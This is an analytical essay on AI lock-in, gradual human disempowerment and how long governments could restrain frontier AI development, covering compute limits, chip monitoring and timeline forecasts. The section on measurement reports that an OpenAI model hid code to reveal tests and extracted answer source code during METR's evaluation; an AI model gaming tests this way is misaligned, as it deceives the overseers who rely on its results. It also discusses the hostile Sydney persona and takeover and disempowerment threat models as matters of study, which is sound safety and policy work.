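OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The same year, 88% of organisations surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business. Yet the US Census Bureau found that fewer than 10% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The Census asked a narrower question, and its sample included many small firms.

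These adoption figures don't measure whether anyone is locked in. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may be able to replace it easily, and a hospital that runs its emergency department on one model counts as a single adopter. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses a year of records from WildChat, a site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. The records cover 167,062 users and 837,989 conversations, about five per user. Many of these people probably used ChatGPT elsewhere too, but a large user count can evidently include a lot of light use. To identify lock-in, researchers need to measure how much worse people do without the tool and how long they take to recover.

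Investment is easier to measure. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite an estimate that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. That shows how fast developers have been expanding, but not how much they have promised to spend.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and that he expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue, so the plan made sense only if revenue kept growing very fast. Three months later, the company reportedly told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that a developer can still cut its plans before it has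 built anything. Once the data centres exist, their owners have more to lose, although AI chips go out of date much sooner than a coal plant wears out.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching the share of an economy's income that goes to workers. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so by that measure AI hadn't yet replaced human work on a large scale when they wrote. They also want statistics on how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These would probably show a change sooner.

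### What happened when people lost a model

| What people lost | When | What replaced it | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, for software developers | July 2025, less than five months after its release | GPT-4.1, a cheaper model | Some developers |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | August 2025, restored within days; retired February 2026 | GPT-5, later GPT-5.2 | Users attached to it |
| ChatGPT, in Italy | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Microsoft's Bing Chat, or ChatGPT through a disguised connection | A deputy prime minister, among others |

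Developers often replace models. In the year that the WildChat records cover, the site changed its version of GPT-4 twice and its version of GPT-3.5 Turbo twice. A business that couldn't operate without a particular model would therefore have trouble lasting a year.

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users becoming attached to an AI model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice that it would retire the model for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that means 0.1% of 800 million, it is 800,000 people. The figure also understates the attachment, because users who didn't pay couldn't choose GPT-4o. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the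 model on 13 February.

Users' attachment to the model therefore delayed this withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI could wait that long. A government that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model might not be able to, but it would also have a better reason to ignore the complaints.

These users lost one model and got another, usually a more capable one, on the same day. Their switch is therefore weak evidence of whether they could manage without any such model.

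Italy came a little closer to testing that. Its data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data and lack of age checks, and OpenAI responded by cutting off Italian users. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the authority's decision disproportionate. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and an age check.

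Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the work of programmers in Italy and other European countries during Italy's block on ChatGPT. Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. But more Italians began using tools that get around internet restrictions, so output may have recovered because people evaded the block rather than because they learned to work without ChatGPT. The service was also only four months old, so few people had had time to forget how they worked before.

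People can easily replace a model, and a national block can be lifted or evaded, but nobody has tested what happens when a society gives up the capability itself. Giving it up would be much more disruptive if every supplier had to withdraw at once.

A withdrawn model can also influence later models. In early 2023, users of Bing Chat met a volatile and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Conversations with it spread through social media and the news, then entered the text developers use to train models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, made by a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Developers usually suppress the character in their products, and it has done little harm so far, but no single company can now remove it from the training material.

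### When users and models repeat each other

Qiu and colleagues think a similar loop could affect people's beliefs. Models learn opinions from their users and repeat them to other users, whose opinions then go into the next round of training. They use "lock-in" to mean that a false belief becomes so dominant that new evidence no longer shifts it.

Suppose many people are trying to estimate the safe dose of a drug. Each makes imperfect measurements and consults the same AI model, whose estimate is based partly on what they have told it. Nobody allows for this, so when the model's estimate matches a user's, the user treats it as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects the user's own opinion.

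Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the model gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the model's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is how much opinion the loop returns for each unit that goes in. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, it is 1.

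If the product is 0.9, each opinion comes back a little weaker on every trip round the loop. Across the whole group, it counts for up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times what it should. People become overconfident, but they still reach the right answer as evidence accumulates. If the product is 1.1, each opinion comes back stronger. After fifty trips, its latest return alone carries 117 times the original weight, and people's early errors outweigh everything they measure later.

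With a million users, even tiny weights would meet the condition, but the weights probably shrink as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. If the model simply averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1) and the product is just λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the model more than their own evidence. That may be common for questions of medicine or law, on which most people have little evidence of their own, and less common for questions about their own jobs. The calculation also leaves out fact-checking and anything models learn from sources other than their users.

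Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop, using a small language model to play both 100 artificial people and an authority that summarised their views and reported back to them. The artificial people debated four topics from an online forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In all eight runs, the group moved towards one extreme and its variety of opinion fell. But the researchers told the artificial people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that real people behave this way.

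Qiu and colleagues sorted the ideas in real users' WildChat messages into a tree of related concepts and measured how far apart they were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test, which is better evidence, since this should happen if each new version had absorbed its users' opinions. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant.

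Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. A new chatbot version might change what people ask about without changing what they believe. And a drop in variety isn't lock-in unless it persists when people hear other views. They suggest a randomised trial with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, which could test both points.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

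Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of society even if AI improves steadily and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Their argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out.

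If AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions stop needing people, and competition pushes each of them to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human judgement risks losing to a faster one. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Human police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that replaces them with automated police may no longer face such refusals.

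AI would also let people act on existing bad incentives more effectively. For example, companies already profit from entertainment that is distracting or addictive, and AI could make it far more so.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failing economy can influence the government that might be expected to correct it, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby and shape public opinion. Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

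AI could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Wages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model of an economy in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting would see them rise for years and might then have little time left.

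All of this depends on future AI that can replace people in almost every role. The present-day examples are weaker. Companies lobby against regulation and states race each other to develop AI, but the same incentives have operated in other industries without removing people from control.

### Would everyone lose power, and would they let it happen?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI could do all the work without humanity as a whole losing economic power. Workers would lose their wages, but the income would go to the people who own the companies and machines. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax those wages at over 50%. On this view, the likely result is that a small group of people becomes extremely powerful. The essay puts the chance of everyone losing power to well-behaved AI at about a tenth of the chance of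 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want.

This is a good objection to the claim about everyone, though the tenfold figure is only a guess. It is less reassuring for people who own nothing. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, and someone who loses their savings after human labour has become worthless can't go back to work. Most people might lose the ability to change things at the same time in both accounts.

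The essay also expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers, who would warn them and help them cooperate. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the paper answers that even if everybody had a perfectly loyal AI representative, these representatives might still fail to solve problems that require cooperation. Rival states in an arms race could send cleverer diplomats who just find cleverer ways to commit to threats. He says he isn't certain, and that it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent. Nobody has good evidence on that yet.

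Another reason to worry less is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that work on the problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help. It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long, since millions of AI researchers could work on fixing it.

Waiting makes people more likely to recognise the problem, but it works only if they still have the power to fix it. Early on, workers can strike and voters can threaten a government that needs their taxes. If they wait until AI has replaced them, they will understand the problem better but be less able to act on it. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, with the added difficulty that the people trying to regain control may have lost their usual means of applying pressure.

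Jedlička objects that people wouldn't wait to resist. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers did the same in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

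He is probably right that there will be conflict, but his examples don't show that resistance succeeds. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had more influence because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance seems most likely to work while employers and governments need the people resisting, which is another reason it matters when they start.

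### Could AI make an institution permanent?

Even very bad governments have so far come to an end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, could change that. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursues a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Lock-in here means a state that is close to impossible to leave.

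Their argument starts with the usual causes of institutional change. Founders die, and successors want something else or interpret the rules differently. Officials rebel, rivals invade and disasters destroy what people have built. An AGI doesn't age, and its owners can copy it exactly. They could store an original that knows what the founders wanted and consult it about new questions. They could also compare the working copies with the original and replace any that had drifted. If the institution had no serious military or economic rival, its AGI workforce could put down revolts and prepare for disasters.

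The part about storage is the easiest to accept. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding instructions, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and repairs damaged copies by majority vote each year. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, which should happen about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, the majority would be wrong about once in two billion years.

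That arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. A design flaw or a clever attack could affect all eleven on the same day. Even storing the instructions perfectly doesn't settle what they mean in circumstances the founders never imagined. Consulting a copy of a founder helps only if that copy would judge the new situation as the founder would have wanted.

The other premises are more demanding. Someone has to make AGI reliably pursue its assigned goals. Someone also has to obtain power that no rival can challenge and want the goals never to change. Jedlička's point about diverging countries counts against anyone obtaining such power, at least for a while. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution would be technically feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that anyone will build one.

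Holden Karnofsky's series of essays argues that this could be the most important century in history. He named lock-in as a weak point of that argument in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* gives a fuller argument, but no experiment can yet test it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the broader and more cautious argument that events this century could have very lasting effects on how good the future is, without necessarily settling everything. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. The standard deviation would fall by only about 18%, so most of what matters would remain undecided. He attributes most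 of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, lists six such causes: institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to change themselves in lasting ways. He isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to make steering them valuable. His one-third is a personal estimate and doesn't come from a calculation others could check.

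If AI brings these changes, they may arrive quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They imagine history since 1925 running ten times faster, with the Cuban Missile Crisis over in 31 hours. People would still think, and parliaments would still work, at their usual speed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions can't be left to superintelligent advisers because they will have to be made before those advisers exist. For example, a deal to share power after AGI has to be made before AGI arrives. That seems plausible, because countries have most reason to agree while each thinks it might lose, and a country that has already won has little reason to negotiate.

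## Estimating when governments could no longer restrain AI development

A deal that countries make before AGI arrives does little if they can't enforce it. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to enforce one. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt before AI becomes smarter than people, so he sets a high standard for restraint. Governments would have to stop frontier development everywhere and convince their rivals that they had. A government that only wanted companies to report test results, or pay for the damage they cause, could still achieve that after losing most of the controls he describes.

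### The plan that has to work

Barnett bases his plan on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a MIRI proposal that he helped write. The proposal calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation used to train AI models. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would stop companies from training new models at a scale they have already reached. People could keep using existing models.

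Governments would enforce this through chips, because inspectors can find and count the thousands that frontier training needs. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move into a monitored data centre. Governments would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research into training dangerous models with less computation. Scher and colleagues think these measures would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

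The proposed limits already leave some gaps. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips performs about 2 × 10²³ in a year. Its owner could therefore pass 10²² operations, the level that requires approval, in 18 days without anyone noticing. Five such clusters working together could reach the banned level in about a year.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

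The fifteen developments, or pathways, that Barnett grades for reversibility fall into four groups.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models longer | Training spread over many small clusters; research restrictions that fail | – |
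| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | – | – |
| Politics | – | Dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as war | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

All the pathways in the "almost impossible" column involve knowledge or files that people can copy. Chips scattered across a country are a "difficult" case because the government could find most of them if it searched hard enough. If someone defeats the monitoring, engineers can repair it. As a last resort, states can switch the chips off and let rivals check that the chips have no power, although the states then can't use them.

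At least one of these judgements looks too mild. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere that widespread chip proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

The pathways also make one another worse. Smuggled chips matter more if people can train a model across many small clusters, and both matter more as training gets cheaper. Barnett thinks six of the seven pathways in the first two groups, all except failed research restrictions, can lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. A reversible failure can therefore have a permanent result. If a company defeats the monitoring for six months and trains such a model, the model will still exist after the monitoring is repaired.

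Some of the effects reinforce themselves. A model that can do AI research makes restrictions on human researchers less effective, and the methods it finds make the next dangerous model cheaper to train. Public dependence on AI gives AI companies more political power, which they can then use to encourage more dependence.

Barnett marks which pathways affect which, but not how strongly or how soon, so nobody can calculate a date from the whole scheme. Some individual pathways are easier to quantify.

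### How quickly a training limit erodes

Suppose a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the computation available to an unmonitored group. If the group runs 16 H100s for a year, the model needs about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 35 times the estimate given earlier for Kimi K2.5. If better methods cut the computation needed by the same factor every year, the group will be able to train the model after:

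years = ln(1000) / ln(rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the rate is the factor of improvement each year. The formula gives the number of years needed for a 1,000-fold improvement. At a rate of 10, that is three years, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

The time is shorter if the group also gains hardware, because its computing power rises while the requirement falls. If its computing power grows by a factor of g each year, through cheaper chips or smuggling, the formula becomes ln(1000) / ln(rate × g).

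| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Years, with the same hardware | Years, if hardware doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The lowest rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the long first phase of training. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also led the treaty proposal. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later phases of training. For each level of ability, he tracked the least computation any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The average, weighted by his own judgement, was about a 60-fold fall per year, but the median was 16-fold. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following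 year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

The rate of 6 is illustrative. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives 10 as its best guess for the other figure, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Varying only that figure across its range puts the date between 1.8 and 10 years away.

A small group would probably improve more slowly than these rates suggest. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the past decade's gains in pre-training came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. For example, Epoch AI reports that replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. For runs of 10²³ operations, about what 16 H100s do in six months, the estimated overall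 improvement is only 2.23 times a year. At that rate, the gap would take 8.6 years to close. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so this figure relies on extrapolating to runs 100,000 times larger.

Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation. A hidden group can use this method only if it has a stronger model to imitate, so stopping progress at the frontier would slow the group too.

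Governments can also try to lower the rate. If restrictions on research held it to a factor of 1.5 a year, the gap would take 17 years to close. Lowering the cluster limit from 16 chips to one would add much less time, about 2.5 years at a factor of 3 a year and eight months at a factor of 60. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain progress for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is practical only while few people can advance the frontier.

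Nobody knows whether 1,000 is the right starting gap. If the real gap is 10,000, the date is about one year later if efficiency improves 10-fold a year, and about two years later if it improves 3-fold. A tenfold error in the gap therefore matters less than the uncertainty over whether efficiency improves 3-fold or 60-fold a year.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

Another way to estimate when restraint fails is to forecast when AI will be able to do AI research by itself. Barnett worries that an AI with this ability could quickly improve training methods without a large training run that inspectors could detect.

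The best-known measure of progress towards this comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon had been doubling every four months.

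Measurements of AI capabilities are getting less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, one was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful.

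The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used these horizons to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. Both of those horizons use an 80% success rate instead of 50%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

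In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, but its new date is earlier than the group's April forecast for the coder.

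The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

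Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several use METR's estimate of the speed-up and others extrapolate from Anthropic's data or staff reports of their own productivity. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

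Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear right answers badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support his view of AI's current abilities. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

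Naam also says these real-world abilities are growing more slowly than the forecasts predict, but the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, from 13% in March. His evidence is a good reason to doubt a date in early 2027 and a weaker reason to expect a wait of decades.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction.

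| Forecaster | Published | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AGI | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The Institute based its dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. It also set a demanding standard for AGI, requiring AI to be better than a professional in the top tenth at every mainly non-physical job. It surveyed people months before METR's report. These differences explain some of the gap. The rest comes from disagreement about whether progress on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to everything else.

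### Why a capability date is not a commitment date

None of these forecasts gives the date when governments could no longer restrain AI development. If Anthropic trains a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027 and keeps it in its own data centres, the American government can still order the company to switch it off. But rivals couldn't verify that the model was gone, and they might respond by training their own.

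Restraint could also fail before AI reaches these milestones. A government that took 2050 as its deadline might find by 2035 that chips had spread too widely, and training had become too cheap, for it to restrain development. The forecasts in Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they can't show what would happen if governments tried.

How long governments have after automated research begins depends partly on whether AI that improves AI makes progress accelerate. Epoch AI describes this with a number for how well extra research effort turns into better software. If the number is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, the process gradually dies out. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI also says that if the biggest efficiency gains need ever larger training runs, a chip shortage might slow the process,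 which would leave governments something to control.

Faster research would also bring forward the dates in the erosion table. If AI doubled the pace of progress in training efficiency, a threefold annual improvement would become ninefold, and the thousandfold gap would close in 3.1 years instead of 6.3.

### Could anyone see the point of no return coming?

Barnett's claim that his pathways have no clear points of no return is truer of some than others.

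Governments could estimate how many untracked chips would be dangerous. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, somebody would need about 16,000 H100s running for a year, so 20,000 missing chips would be alarming but 200 would not. If better methods cut the number of chips needed tenfold each year, 1,600 would be enough a year later and 160 the year after that. A government that kept revising its estimate would know roughly when to start worrying, but not the month in which it became too late to act.

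The release of a model's weights is a clear event that the developer knows about in advance, but it may be unclear whether the model is dangerous. Testers can look for dangerous abilities before a release, though failing to find one doesn't prove that nobody else can draw it out. Even a heavily studied ability can be hard to measure, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The claim is strongest for automated research. Nobody knows how to test whether a model can drive AI progress without people, and the companies with the best evidence don't publish all of it. METR's team didn't expect the acceleration it found, according to thezvi.

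Barnett is right that governments can't count on a visible marker of when they will lose the ability to restrain AI development. But they can estimate a range of dates and set limits in advance, such as how many missing chips they will tolerate.

### Too late already, or years to spare?

One view is that restraint is already infeasible. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which a technology company's co-founder was charged with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, five times the number in the calculation above. Existing models may also meet Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous, which includes models that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. The models speeding up Anthropic's research might qualify.

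Neither argument is conclusive. Satellites can find a building with 16,000 chips because it needs a large power supply. The help that AI gives researchers also takes a lot of computing. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of it a day in October, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. A hidden group with 16 chips would get far less help. The view is more convincing for models already released, since nobody can recall them, but Barnett's plan would let people keep using those.

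The supply of chips gives some reason to be more optimistic. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Governments could therefore track almost every new chip for years to come, even if they never found all the old ones.

This is a good argument that governments could hold back the frontier, which needs huge numbers of new chips. It is a much weaker argument that they could keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, because old chips can do more each year as methods improve. If a tenth of the untracked chips broke down every year, that would offset only a small part of even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. People who expect chip control to keep working for years are also assuming that governments can restrict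 research, or that efficiency improves at a rate near the bottom of the range.

The evidence best supports the view that restraint gradually becomes less effective and more burdensome, as Barnett's own fallback measures show. If people learn to train models across many small clusters, governments can limit the memory allowed in an unmonitored cluster. If that fails, they can lower the number of chips allowed, then ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, and finally rely on spies. Each step intrudes on more people and catches a smaller share of offenders.

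How long a pause lasts also depends on how many countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China that they didn't enforce elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Both delays would be useful, though temporary.

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, also describes a window that is narrowing gradually. It notes that outsiders can see a data centre from space but can't tell what its chips are doing, and it warns that countries may cooperate only after serious incidents. But governments would lose most of their remaining control the day someone published the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model.

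Several observations would help to decide between these views:

- **Missing chips.** Governments could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips they can actually locate. If they can account for nearly all of them, the optimists are probably right about hardware. Tens of thousands of missing chips would support the pessimists, especially if they turned up in many small sites.
- **Progress on a fixed budget.** Each year, researchers could train a new model with 10²³ operations and no help from a stronger model. If it improves as though it had twice the computation of the year before, governments have much longer than if it improves as though it had twenty times as much.
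- **Training across scattered clusters.** Barnett cites a group that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, using the computers of participants who didn't have to trust one another. If such models catch up with the frontier, counting large data centres will tell governments much less.
- **Research without more chips.** If a company's progress keeps accelerating while its computing power stays the same, limits on chips won't hold it back for long.
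- **Inspections.** The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. If the United States and China allowed even one trial inspection of a data centre, Barnett's plan would look considerably less remote.

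## Estimating how long a response would take

If the United States and China agreed tomorrow to inspect each other's data centres, the inspectors would lack much of the equipment they need, because engineers haven't finished designing it. The time needed to finish that work is part of the response lead time, but people often stop counting when a government announces a response or when it takes legal effect, even though it doesn't work yet.

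| Response | Decision | Legal force | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops frontier training | About 20 September 2026 | None needed | Training resumed behind new defences on 1 October 2026 |
| Anthropic stops outside cyber tests | Summer 2026 | None needed | Tests resumed behind new safeguards by 31 August 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | Duties from August 2025 | Unclear; enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
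| EU rules for high-risk uses | Proposed April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028, after a deferral | None yet |
| Illinois audits of AI developers | Signed 2026 | Audits from 2028 | None yet |

### From a proposal to an enforced law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, three years and four months later. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. At the end of August 2026, CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that EU regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI.

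Counting from the proposal is a little unfair to the EU, because the 2021 draft had almost nothing about general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The first enforcement powers came about three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, are taking longer. They were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In July 2026 the EU moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Even if the EU keeps to the new dates, the last of these rules will apply more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

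Illinois's audit law, SB 315, leaves more than a year between signature and the first audits. Some of that time is necessary, because a state can't require audits until there are qualified auditors. California's legislature has passed two bills that would help with this, both of which Lehane supports. One would create a process for designating organisations that can assess AI risks, and the other would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors.

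There is less to measure at the federal level. In September Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and any unfinished bill has to start again in the next one. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, still offered an early outline of what such a law might contain.

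A law can also have some effect before its deadline, because companies prepare for it. But they may equally wait, expecting the deadline to be deferred, as it was for the high-risk rules.

### How quickly a laboratory can stop

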